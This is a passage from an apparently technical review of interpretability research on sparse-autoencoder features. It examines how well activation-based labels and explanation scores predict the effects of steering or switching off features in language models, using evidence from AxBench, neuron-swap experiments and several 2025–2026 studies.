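The argument nevertheless applies more strongly to explanation scores, because a correlation with the output contains some information about the output and an explanation score contains none. Simulation, detection and fuzzing use a label, a scorer model, some texts and the feature's activity on those texts. That activity depends only on the layers up to the SAE. If someone replaced all the later layers, every score would stay the same, but the effect of steering could change completely. This holds whether or not the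 edit leaves $V$.

Scores and effects may still be related in real models. Training adjusts all the layers together, so features that are active on some kind of text may well tend to influence what the model does with that text. How often they do has to be measured.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Guo and colleagues measured this for discovery statistics in four pairs of models and SAEs. They used eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and kept 1,755 prompts. They switched off one feature at a time and recorded the change in the log-probability of the right answer. They then compared this change with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a linear probe, which fits a straight line to the output as the feature's activity varies across prompts. They separately compared the effects the two methods implied for steering.

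| | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off: gradient has the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Switching off: probe has the right sign | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Steering: probe and gradient have opposite signs, where both clearly differ from zero | 5 of 20 | 11 of 42 | 9 of 67 | 2 of 12 |

The probe seems to do much worse than a coin toss partly because of how the researchers counted misses. The probe uses only the feature's activity at the last token of the prompt. If the feature is active earlier but not there, the probe predicts no change, and the researchers counted that as a miss. This happened in about three in ten cases on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models.

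The steering comparison is a fairer test of how misleading activity is, and in it the probe was usually right about the direction of an effect but badly wrong about the size. Where the probe's and the gradient's estimates both clearly differed from zero, their signs agreed in 114 of 141 cases (81%). Among features chosen for their large probe coefficients, they agreed in 58 of 80 (73%). The gradient is a good stand-in for the truth here, since it had the same sign as the measured effect of a small steering step in all 380 cases in which the researchers steered with those features. The gradient's estimate of the effect was typically only 3–5% of the probe's.

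The paper splits the gap between the two predictions into three parts and gives a small example of each. The last column below comes from putting the edited values into the output formula.

| Activity on natural texts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction | True average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
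| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the top row, a straight line through the natural texts misses the curve between and beyond them. In the middle row, which shows the toy model, the probe attributes one feature's effect to another. In the bottom row, the edit is largest on exactly the texts where the output is most sensitive. The probe happens to estimate this edit's effect correctly, while the gradient's estimate is twice the true effect, because a gradient is strictly accurate only for very small changes. The same limitation appeared in the real models. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's highest observed activity, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most of the features in the main selection.

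In one example from the paper, Gemma 2 9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. The researchers ranked features with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates each feature's importance while allowing for features that are active together. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, to 0.353. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this edit was only a quarter of the size. Gradient-based estimates were close to both changes. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required the features chosen by gradient to have the larger effect, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the feature ranked 23rd again had the larger effect, but it moved the probability by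 less than 0.015.

A broader comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task. With steering set to a feature's highest observed activity, the gradient identified the feature with the largest response in 16 of them. FDFI identified it in 3 and the probe coefficient in 1, while random choice would be right in about 3. FDFI had already selected all the candidate features, so this does not show that FDFI is useless for selecting candidates.

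### Swapping a neuron's value

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the effects of labelled neurons directly, again with GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. The paper explains the method with prompts of the form "The year after Y is", for a neuron whose label is "years":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
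3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If it is still 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

The experiments covered six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". The researchers first confirmed that GPT-2 XL could do each task, then made 256 random pairs of prompts and measured how often a swap produced the expected answer. They swapped single neurons and also groups ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. They chose the groups at random, by the explanation scores of labels that mention the concept, or by how much more active each neuron was on the concept's words than on other words in the test prompts.

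Groups of neurons chosen by explanation score did about as well as random groups on most tasks, so the labels were little help in deciding which neurons to edit. They beat random groups only for numbers, and even there did far worse than groups chosen by activity on the test prompts. The researchers also found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

This is among the most direct evidence that a high explanation score need not indicate an effect. But the third method succeeded even though it also relies only on activity. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Activity on the right words was therefore informative, but the labels and their scores lacked much of that information. This is consistent with the sorting tests, where the same labels had low precision and recall.

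One reply, which the paper also makes, is that single neurons are the wrong unit. A model may spread its representation of a year over hundreds of neurons. Swapping one of them then leaves the answer unchanged, even if that neuron contributes to it, because the rest still encode 2023. Swapping all the neurons in a layer did change the answers, most strongly in the first layer. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to swap several layers together to get this effect.

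The test also requires more of a neuron than its label implies. Both prompts in a pair contain an example of the concept, so a neuron that is equally active on every year has the same value in both, and swapping that value changes nothing. Such a neuron could still help make the model answer with a year at all, and "years" would be a fair label for it.

Interventions can also fail for simpler reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a steering test on a toy network that measured exactly zero effect for a feature that did affect the output. The learned direction was opposite to the true one, so trying to strengthen the feature pushed the output below zero, and the network's ReLU set it to zero.

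### Effects of SAE features

SAE features are meant to be better units of analysis than neurons, so the results for neurons may not carry over to them. Tiwari and colleagues looked for a gap between encoded and used information among 16,384 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging statements true or false. They then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched that of a published probe that detects truth from the model's activity, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them according to the gradient. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give about 2.

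The researchers then switched off features in groups of equal size. Switching off 16 features near the top of both rankings changed the answer on 13% of statements, and switching off 54 changed it on 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed it on about 6%, and random features on 1%. The larger effect of the first group was expected, since the researchers chose those features partly by their gradients. The weak effect of the features that matched only the probe is more informative, because it shows that a feature can be closely aligned with a working truth detector and still have little effect on the answer.

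Ranking features by how well they match the probe's direction ignores how active each feature is on the statements. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, the 16 chosen features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) compared the label of a feature in Qwen3-1.7B with the feature's effects. The label, based on the texts that activate the feature most, is "AI self-disclaimer", meaning remarks such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, the model made such remarks in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. When the feature was strengthened moderately, the model began to sound like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. Someone relying on the label might have expected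 more disclaimers.

Many of the philosophical answers were not fully coherent, so part of this change may be damage to the model. Weakening a feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. The researchers also screened the fifty top-ranked features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They attribute this to Qwen's text already breaking down at the strengths that change its style, so the result does not show that such switches are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews earlier work in which steering effects differed from prompt to prompt and sometimes ran against the intended direction.

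### When activity and effect agree

Some of the best data on how often a feature's activity matches its effect come from *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an SAE with 384 features on a model that plans a car's path from one camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. They used an image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, kept everything else fixed, and recorded how each feature's activity changed. They then strengthened the features one at a time and measured the change in braking. If activity predicts effect, the features that become more active when a light turns red should also make the car brake when strengthened.

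Among the features that responded most to the edited images, response and effect had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between them was 0.172, so response accounts for only about 3% of the variation in effect. Gagvani and colleagues describe the relation as positive but moderate, which seems to overstate its strength.

They also ran a broader check on 270 features, using unedited images. For each feature, they measured how its activity correlated with some aspect of the plan across scenes, and compared that with how the same aspect changed when they strengthened the feature.

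| Aspect of the plan | Signs match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | 59.7% | 0.686 |
| Curvature of the path | 40.3% | −0.289 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 |
| Margin between the two best-scoring paths | 58.1% | 0.233 |
| Spread of the candidate paths | 61.5% | 0.231 |

With 270 independent features, chance alone would usually keep the share of matching signs between 44% and 56%. All five figures fall outside that range, but the one for braking is only just outside it, and many of these features are active together, which makes chance deviations larger. Four of the five relations are positive. The correlation for sideways movement is substantial, but the rank correlation is only 0.349, so a few features with large effects probably account for much of it. The relation for curvature is negative, and someone who chose features by their activity would bend the path the wrong way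 more often than not. The researchers attribute this to curvature being numerically sensitive.

The driving study is therefore weak evidence that activity predicts effect. The 73–81% agreement on sign in the language models is stronger evidence, but it covers only cases where both estimates were clear. Neither study used written labels, and a label can lose information that the activity contains, as happened with the GPT-2 XL neurons. A high-scoring label can reasonably guide the search for a feature with a particular effect, but the effect needs a separate check. For small edits, that check takes one backward pass per prompt.

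## Choosing features to steer with

To make a model talk about baseball, a user can search the labels in a feature dictionary for "baseball", strengthen the matching feature and read what the model writes. Steering like this usually takes edits too large for a gradient to predict their effects reliably, and the result to evaluate is a whole passage of text. Researchers therefore steer the model, have a judge model rate the text, and check whether the ratings depend on how they chose the feature.

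### How AxBench scores steering

To steer with a feature, researchers add its direction to the model's activity at one layer while the model writes:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,m\,d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction, $m$ is typically the highest activity recorded for the feature, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor, which sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the text breaks down into repetition.

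Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a test that many later studies use. The steered model answers ordinary instructions. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F}$$

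or zero if any rating is zero.

Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction asks for a pasta recipe. A fluent recipe with one awkward mention of a home run gets $C=1$ and $I=F=2$, so its score is 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A fluent recipe that never mentions baseball scores 0, and so does a page that only repeats the word "baseball". For each concept, the researchers try several steering factors on five instructions, keep the best, and score the answers to five other instructions. If one of those answers scores 1.5 and the other four score 0, the concept's average is 0.3.

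SAE features did worse than that on average. The table shows AxBench's results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov list them in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025).

| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of added weights on examples | 0.602 | 0.580 |
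| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from examples, for both detecting and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activity on texts without the concept from that on texts with it | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, by label | Uses the feature whose label is the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, by activity | Uses the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it | 0.186 | 0.143 |

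AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, so the "by label" row directly measures how well steering works when people choose a feature by reading its label. Choosing by activity instead, without using labels, gave almost the same low scores, so inaccurate labels can't be the main reason for them.

The steering score also has a weakness, because it is calculated without subtracting the score of the unsteered text. Almost any sentence contains "words related to actions", so a feature with that label can get a high steering score without changing the text.

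### Dictionaries with better-scoring labels

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues compared explanation scores with steering scores across 90 SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features each on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five designs at six levels of sparsity for each model. For each SAE, they averaged the explanation scores and the steering scores of the same 100 randomly chosen features, using each feature's label as the concept for steering. The study therefore compares SAEs, not different labels for the same feature.

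The explanation score is the share of 14 passages that a judge model classifies correctly. Four of the passages come from texts that activate the feature and ten are random. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10/14, or 0.71, so an average of 0.75 across a dictionary's features would be only slightly better than that.

The researchers measured agreement between the two averages with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of dictionaries. A pair agrees if the dictionary with the higher explanation score also has the higher steering score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. With $A$ agreeing pairs, $D$ disagreeing pairs and no ties,

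$$\tau=\frac{A-D}{A+D},\qquad \text{share of pairs that agree}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Across the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 dictionaries, tau was 0.298, which means that about 65% of pairs were in the same order on both measures, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for tau, 0.16 to 0.42, corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs being in the same order.

The link was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries.

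| Features active per token | Tau | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| about 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| about 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| about 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| about 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| about 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 dictionaries, and only the first row's value differs clearly from zero. The two negative values could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that better labels go with worse steering in dense dictionaries. Each row also combines three models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between the models.

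Someone choosing a dictionary usually has one model in mind. Within single models, tau was 0.22 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.31 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.46 for Qwen, although the first of these is not clearly above zero. Some of this link probably comes from sparsity. Sparser dictionaries tend to reconstruct the model's activity less accurately, and across the 90 SAEs, worse reconstruction went with both higher explanation scores (tau of −0.43 between explanation score and one measure of reconstruction quality) and better steering (−0.24). Kendall's partial coefficient removes the part of the link that reconstruction quality accounts for:

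$$\frac{0.298-(-0.433)(-0.243)}{\sqrt{(1-0.433^2)(1-0.243^2)}}\approx 0.22$$

By this estimate, about three quarters of the link remains, so a dictionary's average explanation score does predict how well its features steer, but only weakly.

### Input features and output features

The link might be weak because many features hardly affect the output, however well their labels describe them. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly make it produce certain tokens. They first make a list, $\ell$, of the twenty tokens that a feature's direction most promotes, by applying the model's final output step directly to that direction (a technique called the logit lens).

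For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and pick out the most active token in each. With $T$ for this collection of tokens, the input score is the share of them that are also on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by a factor of ten. They then find the token from $\ell$ that the model ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

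$$P=\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,\qquad S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The bracketed term is close to 1 whenever the token ranks near the top, so in practice the output score is roughly how much steering raises the probability of the feature's favoured token.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers greatly strengthened it and had the model continue "She saw a", the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that makes "hair" more likely has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With a suitable steering factor, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

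The researchers computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. Most features had at least one score near zero, and only a few scored high on both. Input features were typically found in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. The few features with two high scores often steered the model towards a word that commonly follows the expected one. For example, strengthening a "contact" feature produced "lenses", and a "mission" feature produced "statement".

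These results are limited evidence about labels, because the input score measures overlap between the tokens a feature responds to and the tokens it promotes. Suppose a feature is active on the words that usually come just before "hair", and it promotes "hair". An accurate label could predict the feature's activity perfectly, but its input score would still be 0. Few features have two high scores because the tokens a feature responds to are often not the ones it promotes, so their rarity doesn't show that features with good labels steer badly.

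### What filtering by output score gains

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features whose output scores passed a threshold.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but even without filtering, its own scores were much higher than AxBench's. The strictest threshold raised the unfiltered score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

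They suggest that the higher starting point could come from a different sample of instructions or variation in the judge. The order of averaging probably contributes too. Arad and colleagues average each of the three ratings over the five answers and then take the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench describes taking a harmonic mean for each answer. Averaging first never lowers the score and often raises it. In the baseball example, one answer had a concept rating of 1 and four had 0. If all five had full marks for instruction and fluency, averaging first would give ratings of 0.2, 2 and 2 and a score of 0.5, while averaging the five harmonic means would give 0.3.

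Filtering also removes concepts from the test. In a related experiment, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. The filtered averages cover only the concepts whose features passed, while AxBench's figures for LoRA and the other methods cover every concept. The filtered SAE features look competitive with LoRA partly because the test no longer includes the concepts that SAE features handle worst. For someone who needs one of those concepts, the output score is still a useful warning that the feature is unlikely to work, and it takes about six seconds to compute.

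### Does the link vanish among the best features?

Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim than a weak link. They argue that among the features that steer best, explanation scores have no relation to steering at all. To find these features, they use the change in token confidence, which measures how much strengthening a feature sharpens or flattens the model's prediction of the next token. In the version they use, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest next token, and

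$$C=-\log p_{\max},\qquad \Delta C=C_{\text{steered}}-C_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Despite the name, a lower $C$ means more confidence. If strengthening a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $\Delta C$ is −1.1. If the probability instead falls to 0.02, $\Delta C$ is 2.3. The researchers ranked features by $\Delta C$, took groups of various sizes from both extremes, and kept whichever group steered best for each SAE. This table shows the average steering scores.

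| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in token confidence | Gain over output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The last column averages 30%, but the paper's abstract gives an improvement of 52.52%, which matches the average gap in percentage points between the two methods' improvements over no selection. For Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports an improvement of 146.28% with the new method and 74.87% with the output score, a gap of 71.41 points. The gaps for the other two models are 62.46 and 23.70 points. Dividing one method's score by the other's gives the improvement a user would see, so 30% is the better figure. Even that may be somewhat generous, because keeping the best of several groups favours groups that did well by luck.

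After this selection, tau between explanation score and steering score fell from 0.298 to 0.082, so the two scores agreed on the order of about 54% of pairs. An October 2025 preprint of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* had based the same claim on a flawed comparison, a tau of −0.069 between explanation scores and each SAE's percentage gain from selection. The same improvement is a smaller percentage gain for an SAE that already steers well. For example, an SAE that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100%, while one that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200% despite scoring lower both before and after selection. The version published at ICLR 2026 fixes this by using the final steering scores.

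The corrected result has a confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.22, so a weak positive link is still possible. The link probably got weaker, though, since the drop is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent.

A bigger problem is that the steering score in this comparison comes from a few selected features, sometimes only one, but the explanation score is the dictionary's average over all 100 features. The researchers did not recompute that average for the selected features. Their result shows that a dictionary's average explanation score is a poor predictor of how well its strongest features steer. It does not show whether, among the selected features, those with better labels steer better.

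### Choosing individual features by score

An appendix to the same paper reports a more direct test of choosing features by explanation score. Within each dictionary, the researchers compared steering with the top-scoring tenth of features to steering with all of them. Using only the top tenth lowered the average steering score by 35% for Gemma 2 2B and 19% for Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% for Qwen. Choosing features by explanation score therefore helped little and often made steering worse.

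One feature in Gemma 2 2B, labeled "the symbol 'pi' in mathematical expressions", has a perfect explanation score of 1.00 but a steering score of 0.00. When the researchers strengthened this feature and had the model continue the words "I heard that", it wrote about people living with the thoughts in their heads. Another feature in the same model has an explanation score of 0.57 but a steering score of 1.32, which is higher than AxBench's average for prompting.

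The second feature's apparent success is weak evidence that steering worked, because its label, "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", is so vague. The steered text in the paper is an ordinary sentence about a shop planning to open a branch. A judge could fairly find actions in it, but also in most unsteered sentences. Vague labels lower explanation scores but can raise the steering score, which may account for some of the drop among the features with the best labels. Subtracting the unsteered text's concept rating from the steered text's would show how much.

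### Choosing features by how well they match a concept

Explanation scores are only one way to choose features by their activity. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by matching features with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the feature was active on more than some share of the post's tokens. They scored these predictions with a version of F1 that gives false alarms more weight than misses. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much.

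Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded features with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches. These features scored close to LoRA on AxBench but below prompting. They also report that matching alone, without the output score, selected features that were "surprisingly causal" of their labels.

This is the best evidence that a close match between a label and a feature's activity can help with steering. Choosing features by activity gained nothing in AxBench, but the task there was different. AxBench sets the concept in advance and requires a feature for it, even if the dictionary has no good one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could pick the 50 best matches from all their tags and features. Their tags also tend to name specific topics, which are easier to bring up in an answer than "mathematical notation". They also tuned some settings to improve the concept ratings of steered text,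 although they held out one layer and several forums from this tuning.

They also found that dense dictionaries can steer successfully, and present this as a contrast with Wang and colleagues. The two findings are mostly compatible, because Wang and colleagues found a weaker link between explanation score and steering among dense dictionaries, and such a dictionary can still contain features that match a concept closely and steer well.

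AI agents that choose features by activity have had mixed results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 tasks. In each task, an agent had to search 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represented a concept such as Portuguese or tax filing. The agents wrote their own test texts and saw which features were active on them. They saw no labels and could not try steering.

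The benchmark scores separation as 100 × (2 × AUC − 1), so 100 means that every text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than every text without it. For steering, a judge rates how present the concept is in a text from 0 to 4. The score is the rating's improvement over unsteered text or text steered in a random direction, whichever is rated higher, as a percentage of the maximum. This baseline prevents a vague concept from getting credit for text that would have appeared anyway.

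| | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reference features chosen by experts | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.91 | 31.47 |
| Worst agent on each measure | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The best agents reached 94% of the experts' score on separation but only 54% on steering. Even the expert features, which separated texts almost perfectly, got little more than half the possible steering score. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that a feature's activity doesn't fully determine the effects of editing it.

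The size of the gap between agents and experts is less certain, because the rules favoured the experts. Each agent's feature had to use a steering factor that kept all five trial answers coherent. The expert features used factors set beforehand, which did not have to pass this check. The steering score ignores incoherence, so stronger steering can raise the score even if it damages the text. In the task on real estate listings, one agent chose a feature that was also active on some other advertisements. This feature steered more strongly than the more selective one that two other agents chose, but 52.5% of its answers were broken or severely repetitive, compared with 32.5% for the more selective feature.

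Separation and steering were also more closely related than the averages suggest. These are the results of four agents on the Portuguese task.

| Agent | Separation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Kimi K3 (chose the experts' feature) | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 0.0 |

The three features that separated Portuguese well also made the model write in Portuguese. Claude Opus 5 chose the feature that failed to steer, even though its tests had shown that the feature was more active on an English sentence than on a Portuguese one. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature was much less active on Portuguese than the experts' feature but steered slightly better, so a feature does not need to be strongly active on a concept to steer towards it.

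Across all ten agents, average separation and average steering have a rank correlation of 0.73. This suggests that checking activity carefully improves the odds of finding a feature that steers. The evidence is weaker than a comparison of individual features would be, because more capable agents may do better at both.

### Predicting steerability from a feature's direction

Some researchers have looked for ways to predict steerability without using labels or steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the directions of a feature's neighbours indicate how much steering strength it needs. They picked features connected with refusing requests and found the smallest steering strength at which each raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's neighbour density, the average cosine similarity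 between its direction and the 50 nearest directions in the dictionary.

In Gemma 2 9B, features with denser neighbourhoods needed less steering strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at layer 20. In one test on the smaller Gemma model, neighbour density predicted the strength needed better (−0.44) than a brief trial of steering at low strength did (−0.34). However, the correlation nearly disappeared at the deepest layer tested in the smaller model, and it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.19 and −0.22 at two layers). In Qwen3-8B, density did not predict the strength needed among features that reached the threshold, and the features that never reached it tended to have denser neighbourhoods.

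The relation in Gemma probably arises because steering with one feature also pushes the model along similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ units of one moves the activity by $\alpha c$ along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other features. An easily steered feature may therefore benefit from its neighbours' effects adding to its own. Neighbour density indicates how strongly a feature must be steered, but not whether the effect will match its label. Khan and colleagues studied only refusal and left side effects for later work.

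*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses statistics on a feature's direction, its activity, the features active alongside it and its direct effect on output tokens to predict how consistently the feature will steer and how large its side effects will be. The best predictor differed between models, so someone working with a new model would first have to steer with a sample of its features to find out which statistic to trust.

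## Labels that describe a feature's effects

Texts that activate a feature don't show how it affects the model's output, which helps explain why labels based only on those texts are a poor guide to steering. Researchers can instead give the explainer model examples of how the output changes when they strengthen the feature. They can also score any label on how well it describes that change. Labels based on effects usually score better, but the improvement is often modest.

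### Scoring a label on steered text

One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It is active in passages where such a word is likely to come next. Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of those passages, and the feature's detection score is only 0.6, not far above guessing, even though one word is enough to describe its effect. They argue that describing when such a feature is active can require working out much of what the model has computed up to that point. Doing so gets harder as models take on harder tasks, while the effect may stay simple.

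They therefore devised an intervention score. For a prompt $x$, let $G(x)$ be the model's ordinary continuations and $G_I(x)$ its continuations with the feature strengthened. The score of a label $z$ is

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i)-\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big]$$

where $p(z\mid i)$ is the probability that a scorer model gives the label after reading the continuation $i$. Suppose the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.1% after ordinary text and 2% after steered text. The score is then log(0.02/0.001), or about 3. A label that fits both texts equally well scores zero, so a vague label such as "words related to actions" gains little here, whereas it can get a high steering score in AxBench.

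Scores are comparable only between interventions of the same strength. If researchers push hard enough in any direction, even a random one, the model repeats a few tokens, and a label that names those tokens will score well. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions from $p$ to $p_I$:

$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t p(t\mid x)\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p_I(t\mid x)}\Big]$$

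This is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For example, if steering takes the same fraction of each usual token's probability and gives it to tokens the model would almost never produce, a divergence of 0.5 means that about 39% of the probability has moved. For each feature, the researchers searched for the steering strength that produced their target divergence.

The experiment used 40 prompts per feature, each cut off at the first token on which the feature was active. For 10 of the prompts, an explainer model was given the next tokens that became more likely under steering, and it used them to write a label. The other 30 prompts were used to generate continuations of up to eight tokens for scoring. The labels scored clearly higher than the same labels shuffled among features, so the score measures something about how well a label matches a feature's effect. Scores were higher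 in later layers, which are closer to the output.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores at layer 32, and little correlation in early layers or the last one. They give no coefficient. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a negative correlation with several activation-based scores, but Paulo and colleagues compared intervention scores only with fuzzing scores. Each feature had two labels, one based on the texts that activate it, which received the fuzzing score, and one based on its effects, which received the intervention score. The result suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. It does not show that labels with high fuzzing scores describe effects badly, because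 those labels never received an intervention score.

### Two tests for every label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did put both kinds of label through the same test of effects. They studied about 12,000 SAE features and neurons from four models and obtained labels in three ways:

- **Activating texts.** The explainer sees the texts on which the feature is most active.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction $v$, as Arad and colleagues do for their output score. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, $w=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$. Here LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activity into token scores. The explainer sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
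- **Token change.** The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts, with and without the feature held at a high value. The explainer sees the 20 tokens whose scores rose most on average and the 20 whose scores fell most.

By the paper's estimates for Gemma 2 2B, projection takes about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts, and token change takes about 390 times less.

In the input test, a model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activity is higher on the first five. This test is easy to pass, especially for neurons. A wrong label for an SAE feature usually fails because the feature is at zero on all ten sentences. A neuron nearly always has some activity, so even an irrelevant label should pass about half the time.

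In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four settings of the feature, which gives twelve texts. Two settings strengthen the feature and two weaken it, with target divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. Two other features, chosen at random, supply twelve texts each. A judge model reads the label and the three sets of texts. The label passes if the judge picks the set from the labeled feature, which happens a third of the time by chance.

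The table shows the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first. A residual SAE is trained on the running total of activity that passes from layer to layer, and an MLP SAE on what one component of a layer adds to that total.

| Basis of the label | Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
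| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Activating texts, best of several by simulation score | – | – | – | 89.8 / 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
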